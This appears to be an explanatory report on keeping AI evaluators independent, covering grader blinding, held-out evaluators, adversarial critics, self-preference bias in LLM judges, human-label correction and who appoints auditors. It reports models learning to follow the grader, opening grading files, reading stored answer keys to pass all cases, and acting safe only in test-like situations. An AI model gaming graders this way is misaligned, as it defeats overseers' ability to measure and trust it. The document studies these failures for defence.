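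| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

To check whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers taught four versions about harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and attributed each preference to the grader, users, the leadership or EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more when its preference conflicted with another party's. Behaviour changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The increase in following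 the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker and less consistent on the other two.

Other evidence suggests that reward-seeking isn't inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models that learned to exploit their rewards mostly learned tricks specific to particular situations, with little effect elsewhere. The o3 result shows that training can produce a general tendency to follow the grader, but a developer would have to measure its own model to know whether the model has that tendency.

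More varied training tasks may make the generator more likely to learn reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, each with a different loophole. With a fixed amount of training, the generator can practise each loophole only a hundredth of the time, but reward-seeking helps on every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at first. If that is right, the variety that developers often add to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks could encourage reward-seeking instead. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for testing such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

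### Hiding the evaluator from the generator

If a generator adapts to information about its grader, the team should blind the generator as well as the evaluator. The team may need to tell the generator that its readers have no medical training, but should withhold which judge will read the answer, how the rubric weights each criterion and which questions are part of a test.

The team also has to keep the generator from accessing the grading files. According to Højmark and colleagues, the o3 versions looked for or opened the grader's files in up to a third of runs on some tests. In one of Wahi's systems, agents found stored answer keys and passed 100% of the cases, although their true pass rate was 68%. Running the generator somewhere that doesn't contain the files is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to look.

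Blinding can't fully hide an evaluator that supplies the reward. Over thousands of training steps, the generator learns from the rewards which outputs that evaluator scores highly, even if the evaluator is never named. Only an evaluator whose scores never reach the generator's training can stay hidden from it.

### A second evaluator that never trains the generator

The company therefore needs two evaluators. One supplies the rewards, and the other, the held-out evaluator, only measures progress:

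| | Training evaluator | Held-out evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A different family from the generator | A different family from both |
| Source of correct verdicts | Physicians' labels on one set of answers | Other physicians' labels on a separate set |
| What it earns points for | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| Criteria | The rubric | The rubric, and a separate overall judgement made without it |
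| Where its scores go | Into the generator's training | Only to the team |

The overall judgement is included because two evaluators using the same rubric both miss whatever it omits. Even with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

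A held-out evaluator that is too expensive to mark every training answer can still be affordable for occasional checks. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, only once every 20 steps.

The team then plots both scores over training. These invented scores show what to look for:

| Training step | Training evaluator | Held-out evaluator | Gap |
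|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 100 | 52 | 44 | 8 |
| 200 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 300 | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| 400 | 71 | 47 | 24 |

A widening gap is the warning sign, but it can have a harmless cause. Up to step 200, both scores rise, and the gap could be growing just because one evaluator gives more points for the same improvement. After that, the training score rises while the held-out score stalls and then falls. Yang and colleagues ignore the size of the gap because an evaluator that always scores 10 points too low shifts its whole curve down but can't make it turn downwards. The held-out evaluator's mistakes could still change as the answers change, so someone should read a sample of the answers on which the two evaluators disagree.

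Wahi's system warns whenever the score on its training cases rises and the score on held-out cases does not. The same rule works for two evaluators, but a single dip can be due to chance. If scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points across questions, the average over 300 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The team should use the same questions each time and wait for two or three poor results in a row before it stops training.

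In the example, the company would probably keep the version from step 200. But choosing a version by its held-out score makes that score slightly too high. If 30 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear almost 3 points better than it is. The company should therefore get its published score from new questions, preferably graded by physicians or a third evaluator that played no part in the choice. The held-out evaluator also gradually loses its independence if the team keeps adjusting the training recipe to raise its scores.

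Some problems won't appear in the plot. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to exploit loopholes, for example by appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests, while their normal performance score stayed the same or improved. The held-out questions have to test for the behaviour the team is worried about, and some should look like ordinary use.

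Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a check that needs no second evaluator. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words without the rubric:

self-internalisation gap = average of [ log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric) ]

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the generator learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. In all four training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. This makes it an easy signal to use for running the held-out evaluator early. It can't replace that evaluator, because it depends on how the generator interprets the rubric and would miss anything the rubric leaves out.

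### Paying a critic to find faults

Developers can go further and give the evaluator a reward opposed to the generator's, as Drexler suggests for systems that check one another. Opposed rewards alone don't make the evaluator accurate. If the company rewarded the evaluator for every rejection, it would get the maximum reward by rejecting everything, including the 60% of answers that are good. To prevent this, a source independent of both systems has to confirm each fault the evaluator reports.

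In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such an outside validator to train models to write short biographies. The generator writes a biography, and the critic picks out one fact that is probably wrong. A validator then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns a point, and otherwise the generator does. Both models then train on the results. With eight-sentence biographies, the share of facts that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9% for Qwen3-8B. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed almost six times as many checks.

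The researchers then removed parts of the arrangement, using the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Arrangement | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts instead of the validator's | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| A critic that doesn't train | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| A critic that keeps training | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Training with random verdicts made the model slightly worse. The fixed critic produced the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the generator learned to state fewer facts. In a similar experiment with computer code, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator learned to avoid them. For a critic that kept training, that share stayed above 39%.

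The arrangement depends on the validator, and most medical advice can't be checked with anything like a Wikipedia lookup. Physicians could check a sample of the critic's objections, though that would be much slower. Wu and colleagues also started the generator and the critic from the same model, so the critic may not question a claim that both models get wrong, and the validator checks only what the critic questions. A critic from another model family would reduce this risk, and the validator could also check some randomly chosen claims.

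A critic's objections also shouldn't serve as the final score. The critic looks for the worst fault in each answer, so it may object as often to a model that makes one minor slip per answer as to one that makes several dangerous mistakes.

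## Testing whether the independence is real

The company with the medical model can hide every name, choose unrelated judges, give them separate rewards and still end up with evaluators that aren't independent. An answer's style may reveal its author, or a judge whose lineage record shows no link to the generator may have learned from the generator's outputs. Five tests can detect such failures, and the easiest is to ask the evaluators to identify who wrote the answers they have been reading.

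### Ask evaluators to guess the source

Medical researchers check blinding by asking patients or assessors to guess who received which treatment. A blinding index turns the guesses into a number. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare the main ones. Bang's index gives each treatment group its own value:

Bang index = share of guesses that are right − share that are wrong

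"Don't know" answers count towards the total but not towards either share. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect knowledge gives 1. Values between −0.2 and 0.2 are acceptable by a common rule of thumb.

One of their examples is close to an AI evaluation. Cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) and guessed which had produced each one. They attributed 557 of the AI's 1,740 interpretations to the AI and 427 to a sonographer, and answered "don't know" for 756. The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07, for the AI's interpretations and 0.09 for the sonographers', so the cardiologists could barely tell the two apart. Blinding failed badly in *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*, where the supposedly blinded assessor had indices of 0.48 and 0.46.

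The James index gives one value for the whole trial. It is 0 if everyone guesses correctly and 1 if everyone answers "don't know", and values above 0.5 usually count as adequate blinding. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) shows how the index can mislead. It is 0.5 both if everyone guesses at random and if half the participants name their treatment correctly while the other half answer "don't know". The share of "don't know" answers also varies with how staff ask the question. In one heart trial, it was 29% at one site and 72% at another. Petroff and colleagues therefore recommend making everyone guess, which is easy to require of an LLM judge.

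If everyone has to choose between two sources, Bang's index becomes 2p − 1, where p is the share of correct guesses. The same idea works for any number of sources, k:

index = (share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Suppose the company's evaluators read 400 answers, 50 from each of eight models, and name the right model for 150 of them, or 37.5%. Random guessing would average 12.5%, so the index is (0.375 − 0.125) / 0.875, or 0.29. They would get this result if they recognised 29% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest. The 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.34. With only 40 guesses, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.46.

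The sample needs equal numbers of answers from each model. If 150 of the 400 came from one model, an evaluator who named that model every time would also be right 150 times. Bang's index has a similar weakness. In one acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients in the acupuncture group thought they had received the real treatment, and so did 36 of 45 in the sham group. The patients' guesses hardly depended on what they had received, so the blinding had worked. But the index was 0.50 for the acupuncture group and −0.60 for the sham group, which looks like two failures of blinding.

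The company should ask evaluators to guess the source only after it has saved all the scores, because evaluators will learn from the question that the source matters. It should also ask for their reasons, as *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* did. An evaluator who points to a recurring phrase has found a leak that the company can fix. One who says "this was the best answer, so it must be from the biggest developer" may only be guessing from reputation.

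A judge can favour a style it can't identify, so a low index doesn't prove that the judge is independent. In the preference leakage study, judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers but favoured them anyway. A judge may also recognise a source and still score it fairly, so a high index doesn't prove bias.

### Swap the labels and count changed verdicts

To find out whether a fact affects the verdict, the company can change that fact and leave the answer alone. The judge marks each answer once with the label "the company's model" and once with "a rival's model", in separate conversations. The company does the same with a sentence about the launch and a neutral sentence of similar length. It also runs one prompt twice without changing anything, because judges are somewhat inconsistent anyway. These invented results are for 400 answers:

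| What changed between the two runs | Fail became pass | Pass became fail | Net change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| "A rival's model" became "the company's model" | 34 | 10 | +6 points |
| A neutral sentence became the launch notice | 21 | 15 | +1.5 points |

If the label had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 34 to 10 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The split for the launch notice could easily be chance, but the 95% interval for its effect extends to about 4 points, so the test doesn't show that the notice is harmless. If 10% of verdicts change, the company needs about 870 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 3 points. The consequence notices described earlier had an average effect of less than 3 points, even on the benchmark where the effect was clearest.

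The company should report the changes in each direction as well as the net change. Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that change, but for date labels they report the net difference in how often the judge chose the first text. In the invented example, 44 verdicts changed, but the net change would be only 24. The net change matters most when comparing two models, but the total number of changes matters more when each verdict decides whether a patient sees an answer.

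Reading a judge's explanations can't replace this test. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled each text with a year, either 1950 or 2025. For factual answers, swapping the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the text labelled 2025, but its explanations never mentioned the date, so someone who read only those would have missed the bias. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points.

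The order of the answers also needs swapping, and the results can reveal a judge that hardly considers the content. In *Who Judges Matters*, reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Suppose a judge prefers one answer but makes random slips, choosing it with probability p each time. Its two verdicts then conflict with probability

2p(1 − p)

which can't exceed 50%. A higher rate means that the order itself is affecting the judge. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the winner changes with probability

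q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma 2's verdicts changed in 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to choosing the first answer about 88% of the time. Qwen 2.5's verdicts changed in 42.1% of pairs, which could come from random slips, a weaker preference for one position, or both.

Swap tests detect only the influence of facts the experimenter changes. They can't detect a preference for the generator's wording or ideas, which stay the same whichever label the answer carries.

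### Compare different judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters*, published in September 2026, offers a way to measure such a preference across model families. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, on 194 questions, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The winner of each comparison scored 1 and the loser 0, but both scored 0.5 if reversing the order changed the winner. A family's support from a judge is its average score from that judge.

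A simple check for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers an average of 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, Qwen appears heavily biased and Yi almost perfectly fair.

But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment and Yi's the weakest, so a fair judge would also have given Qwen more support. The corrected measure removes this difference in quality by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge:

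lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other three judges | Lift | Gap by the misleading method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift. (Llama's lift differs slightly from the subtracted figures because of rounding.) The methods disagree because the misleading gap includes the strength of a family's answers, while the lift does not. A judge's support for its own family is 0.5 + b + g, where b is the strength of the family's answers and g is the extra support from that judge. With four families, and with b and g each defined to average zero across them, the misleading gap equals 4/3 × (b + g) and the lift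 equals 4/3 × g. For Qwen, quality accounts for 0.084 of the 0.160 gap. Answer Rank Bias, the measure from the Stanford medical study, also compares different judges on the same answer.

The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, which is large enough to affect results. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. With 194 questions, the 95% interval for each family's lift is about ±2.6 points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many questions.

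The result also depends on which other judges are included. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell to 0.037. Inconsistent judges can also hide a preference, because a pair counts as a tie when reversing the order changes the winner. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 0.211, but these pairs probably differ from the rest in other ways.

The company can run a smaller version with its sister model and one unrelated judge. Suppose the sister model gives the new model 78 points and a rival 70, while the unrelated judge gives them 71 and 69. Relative to the unrelated judge, the sister model favours the new model by (78 − 70) − (71 − 69) = 6 points. Subtracting twice cancels out the difference in answer quality and each judge's general strictness. The company still can't tell which judge is wrong, since the unrelated judge might be biased towards the rival.

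Recording how well each judge predicts each answer can help explain a lift. On average, the judges gave each token a probability of about one half when the answer came from their own family and about one quarter when it came from another. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of shared family fell by 61%. This is consistent with the familiarity explanation for self-preference but doesn't prove it, because more predictable text could also be better. Only an experiment that changes predictability without changing quality could settle the question. A large difference in predictability is still a reason to look more closely at a judge's verdicts.

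### Separate favouritism from incompetence

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may not be able to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a test called the Evaluator Quality Baseline to distinguish these cases:

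1. Find questions that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and repeat the comparison.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

On a mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%. It voted for other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, so only the difference of 20 percentage points counts as self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 4.7 percentage points more often.

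The researchers applied the test to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng. Only 51% of the findings remained statistically significant, and only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

This correction may sometimes go too far. In one set of news summaries, GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own by 22.8 points. But those summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and may still have been better than GPT-4's. The judges and the substitute models had similar overall win rates, but that doesn't guarantee that the two answers in any given pair were equally bad.

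A judge can pass this test and still share the generator's mistakes. The test mainly helps with choosing a remedy, since a judge that can't recognise the right answer needs a reference answer or a more capable replacement.

Sometimes a judge prefers its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how often this preference was justified in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known answers. On the mathematics test, when exactly one of two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time.

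Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a weaker model's on 1,000 questions where exactly one of the two is right, and its own answer is right on 960. If it picks its own answer on 950 of those 960 and on 34 of the other 40, then 950 of its 984 votes for itself, or 96.5%, are correct. But it has also voted for 34 of its 40 wrong answers, or 85%, and an evaluation meant to catch mistakes should report that figure.

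The number of mistakes also determines the sample size. The baseline for Qwen2.5-72B on the mathematics test used only 20 wrong answers. If a judge gets 5% of questions wrong, the company needs 4,000 questions to collect 200 mistakes, or fewer if it chooses harder questions.

One possible remedy is to have judges reason at length before they choose an answer, but the two studies got different results. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the Evaluator Quality Baseline, the benefit was inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B's excess preference on the mathematics test rose from 9.4 points without reasoning to 18.9 points with it.

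*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still finds substantial bias after checking for competence. Models needed at least 80% accuracy on 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The researchers then measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer over one of equal quality, showing each pair in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given third-party answer over another of equal quality. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three showed little preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, at 0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for others', at −0.229.

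These results also depend on two LLMs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which decided which answers were equal in quality. Human experts agreed with the resulting classification in about 80% of difficult cases. The subtraction also compares one judge's verdicts on different answers, so if LongCat writes long answers and rates long answers highly whoever wrote them, it would seem to favour itself. Having other judges compare the same pairs would help rule this out.

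Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models with little preference, chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and a third-party answer just as rarely. It almost never stuck to a choice when the order changed, so its score near zero shows inconsistency rather than fairness.

The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate averages from individual models. Across the 20 models, the average preference was only about 0.02 because biases in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The Evaluator Quality Baseline removed most self-preference overall but left a clear effect in several Qwen models. The company therefore has to test its own judge, because a small average effect across many models is weak evidence about any one of them.

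### Compare the judge with blind human labels

The tests so far can show that a judge favours one model, but correcting the scores requires trusted verdicts on some of the answers. To get these, the company can have physicians mark a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided.

Most evaluation teams treat an LLM judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them informally, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version of this idea, the company measures how often the judge passes good answers (t) and bad answers (f), then calculates

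corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the physicians' labels give these rates:

| | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 82% | 79% |
| Good answers that the judge passes (t) | 95% | 95% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes (f) | 30% | 15% |
| Corrected pass rate | 80% | 80% |

The new model's 3-point lead disappears when the company corrects for the judge's error rate on each model separately, because the judge was more lenient towards the new model's bad answers. Using one average error rate for both models would have left part of the false lead in place.

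The correction removes bias, but the company still needs many labels. If it labels 300 of the new model's answers and 60 are bad, the 95% interval for f runs from about 18% to 42%. Raising f alone from the bottom of that interval to the top would lower the corrected pass rate from 83% to 76%.

There is also a limit on how many human labels a judge can replace. With the most efficient simple correction and plenty of judge verdicts on unlabelled answers, the number of labels needed falls to a fraction

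1 − ρ²

of the original, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the physicians'. In the example, ρ is about 0.68 for the new model, so 300 labels would be worth about 550 without a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved even less. The limit is most serious for the newest models, because a more accurate judge may not exist.

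Human labels also contain errors. In *Who Judges Matters*, three researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing the sources. The team excluded one researcher under preset rules, partly because that person's labels rarely matched the others'. The other two agreed on only 266 pairs. The company should therefore have at least two physicians mark each answer separately and report how often they agree.

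*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) describes a test that can check whether an evaluator understands the labelling criteria when no labels are available. For each item, the evaluator has to produce a similar example that should receive the same label. A program then checks the example in one of two ways, chosen at random. Under the test's assumptions, an evaluator that doesn't know the criteria has at most a 1 in 64 chance of passing three rounds. But an evaluator closely related to the model it judges could understand the criteria perfectly, pass every round and still favour that model.

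### Keep records that an outsider can check

A developer that reports good results on all five tests is still asking readers to trust its account. It can make that account checkable by keeping these records:

| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The prompts, rubric, weights and pass mark, fixed before the first run | Whether the developer changed the rules after seeing scores |
| Each judge's exact version, settings and date of use | Whether a repeat uses the same judge |
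| Every request and reply, including failed and repeated runs | Whether the published scores follow from the verdicts, and whether the developer kept only the best run |
| The human labels, with the labellers' instructions | How often people agreed with the judge and with one another |
| Every exclusion, with its reason and date | Whether the developer dropped inconvenient results |

The public archive prepared for *Who Judges Matters* contains most of this material, including the prompts, settings, human labels and all 9,312 judgments. The researchers also explained why they dropped a fifth model family, Falcon. Its judge declared a tie in 88.5% of comparisons, and they had set their exclusion criteria before calculating any family preference.

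A developer can prove that it chose its prompts before an evaluation without revealing them until afterwards. Before the evaluation, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It publishes the file afterwards, and anyone can then check that the two match. The file should include a long random string, or an outsider might be able to guess a short prompt and confirm the guess against the hash.

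The version name in a log doesn't prove which model acted as the judge. Most teams reach a judge through an API, a connection to a model running on someone else's computers. The provider might update the model without renaming it, use a compressed copy to save money, or send some requests to a smaller model. A model's answer when asked its name is also poor evidence, because developers can train or instruct it to give any name.

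If the judge's weights are public, the company can run its own copy and compare that copy's answers with the API's. For example, it could collect 20 answers to each of 50 short prompts from each source, using the same settings. It then calculates how much the two sets differ, such as in how often each answer appears. To see how large a difference chance would produce, it shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two sets and repeats the calculation 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 990 of the shuffled ones, the API is probably running a different model or different settings. The test can miss a substitution that affects only a few requests.

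A closed model has no public copy to compare with, so the company can only check whether the API's behaviour has changed since an earlier date. It can have the judge mark the same 200 answers at the start and end of the evaluation. If many more verdicts change than between two runs on the same day, the company should stop combining scores from before and after the change. It should mix these checks in with ordinary requests, because a provider that recognised them could send only the checks to the original model.

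## Who should appoint the evaluator and keep the list of identities

Hiding names keeps the judge from knowing which model is which, but the developer still knows. If the developer also picks the judge, writes the prompt, watches the scores come in and decides which results to publish, it can get the result it wants even if every judgment is properly blind.

### How a developer can steer blind verdicts

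Suppose the company's medical model and a rival's are equally good. The company tries four judges with three prompts each, so it can choose from 12 set-ups. Chance and the judges' tastes make the gap between the two models vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the 12 gaps are independent, the most favourable one will put the company's model ahead by about 3.3 points on average. An outsider who inspects only that set-up will find an unrelated judge, a blinded prompt and no names.

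Seeing early scores also helps a company get the result it wants. A standard significance test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equal models. If the company runs the test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. The company can then choose not to publish the result if it favours the rival's model.

A developer can bias an evaluation without being dishonest. After seeing a low score, they may sincerely believe that the judge misapplied the rubric, and try another judge. Publishing a hash of the prompt before the evaluation doesn't prevent this if the developer has already done trial runs. Someone who gains nothing from the result therefore has to make these decisions.

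### Auditors that factories couldn't choose

The best evidence on who should appoint an evaluator comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories hired and paid their own auditors. Under state rules meant to prevent cheating, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Even so, some auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

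Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000.
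3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The auditors' honesty therefore depended on who hired and paid them, and on whether anyone checked their work. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard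 deviations.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues think each part needs the others. For example, an auditor hoping for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks one reading in five.

Most of this applies to human graders and evaluation firms, which also want repeat business. An LLM judge earns no fee, but a developer can still look for a lenient one and keep using the judge that passes the most answers. Assigning judges at random from a list of competent, unrelated ones would prevent that. The auditors in Gujarat knew which plants they were visiting, so the experiment also shows that changing evaluators' incentives can help without blinding.

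Re-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation because two physicians often disagree about the same answer. A mismatch between them is weaker evidence that the first grader was wrong than a mismatch between two laboratories measuring the same chimney. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest audits. An AI developer that receives a bad evaluation may face no penalty.

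### Sponsors and study results

In medical research, studies can favour the sponsor's product even when blinding is in place, if the sponsor makes the other decisions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined research comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were about 30% more likely to favour the sponsor's product, according to Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, in the Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017). If 50 of 100 independent studies favour a drug, about 65 of 100 sponsored ones would.

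The usual checks for bias, such as randomisation and blinding, did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies reported satisfactory blinding more often than the others, but their conclusions matched their results about 17% less often. The review lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, designs the study and selects results to report. An AI developer can influence an evaluation in all these ways. It can compare its model with a rival's older version, test only the subjects its model is good at, or describe a tie as "matching the leading model".

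The finding is a good reason not to treat a blinded evaluation as independent when the developer controlled everything else. But the 30% is not an estimate for AI evaluations, and some of it may not be bias. Sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random, and companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work.

Firms that evaluate models can have a similar conflict if they also sell training data to developers. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) point out that the same annotators might write a model's training answers and later grade its outputs. They simulated two such firms with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found preference leakage even though neither firm cheated. GPT-4o preferred its own customer's model in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude preferred that model in 39.1%.

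### What developers do now

Developers often use their own models to evaluate other models they have built. Claude reviewed the risk assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also used Claude to search for cases where Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged.

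Claude did the review because a person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 75 working years. Claude found the known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about incidents of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about kinds that Claude doesn't recognise as a problem. An unrelated model could check for those by reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

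Involving an outsider had already helped before the wider search. Anthropic noticed that the first scan had missed a set of transcripts only when it was collecting files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Those files contained a fourth incident.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Each model was therefore judged by a different developer, which had no commercial reason to favor it. But each company chose tests it had developed while working on its own models, and knew whose model it was testing. Because the testing was mutual, each company could also have hoped to get a kind report in return for giving one. Nothing suggests that either did, but a third party could remove the doubt by mixing the outputs of both companies' models and labeling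 them with codes before anyone judged them.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

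For this October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

METR had much better access for another assessment, published in November, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR considered most informative,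 saying it could help other developers move faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two audiences. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Both statements are compatible with the same estimate, but only METR knew how close that estimate was to 2.

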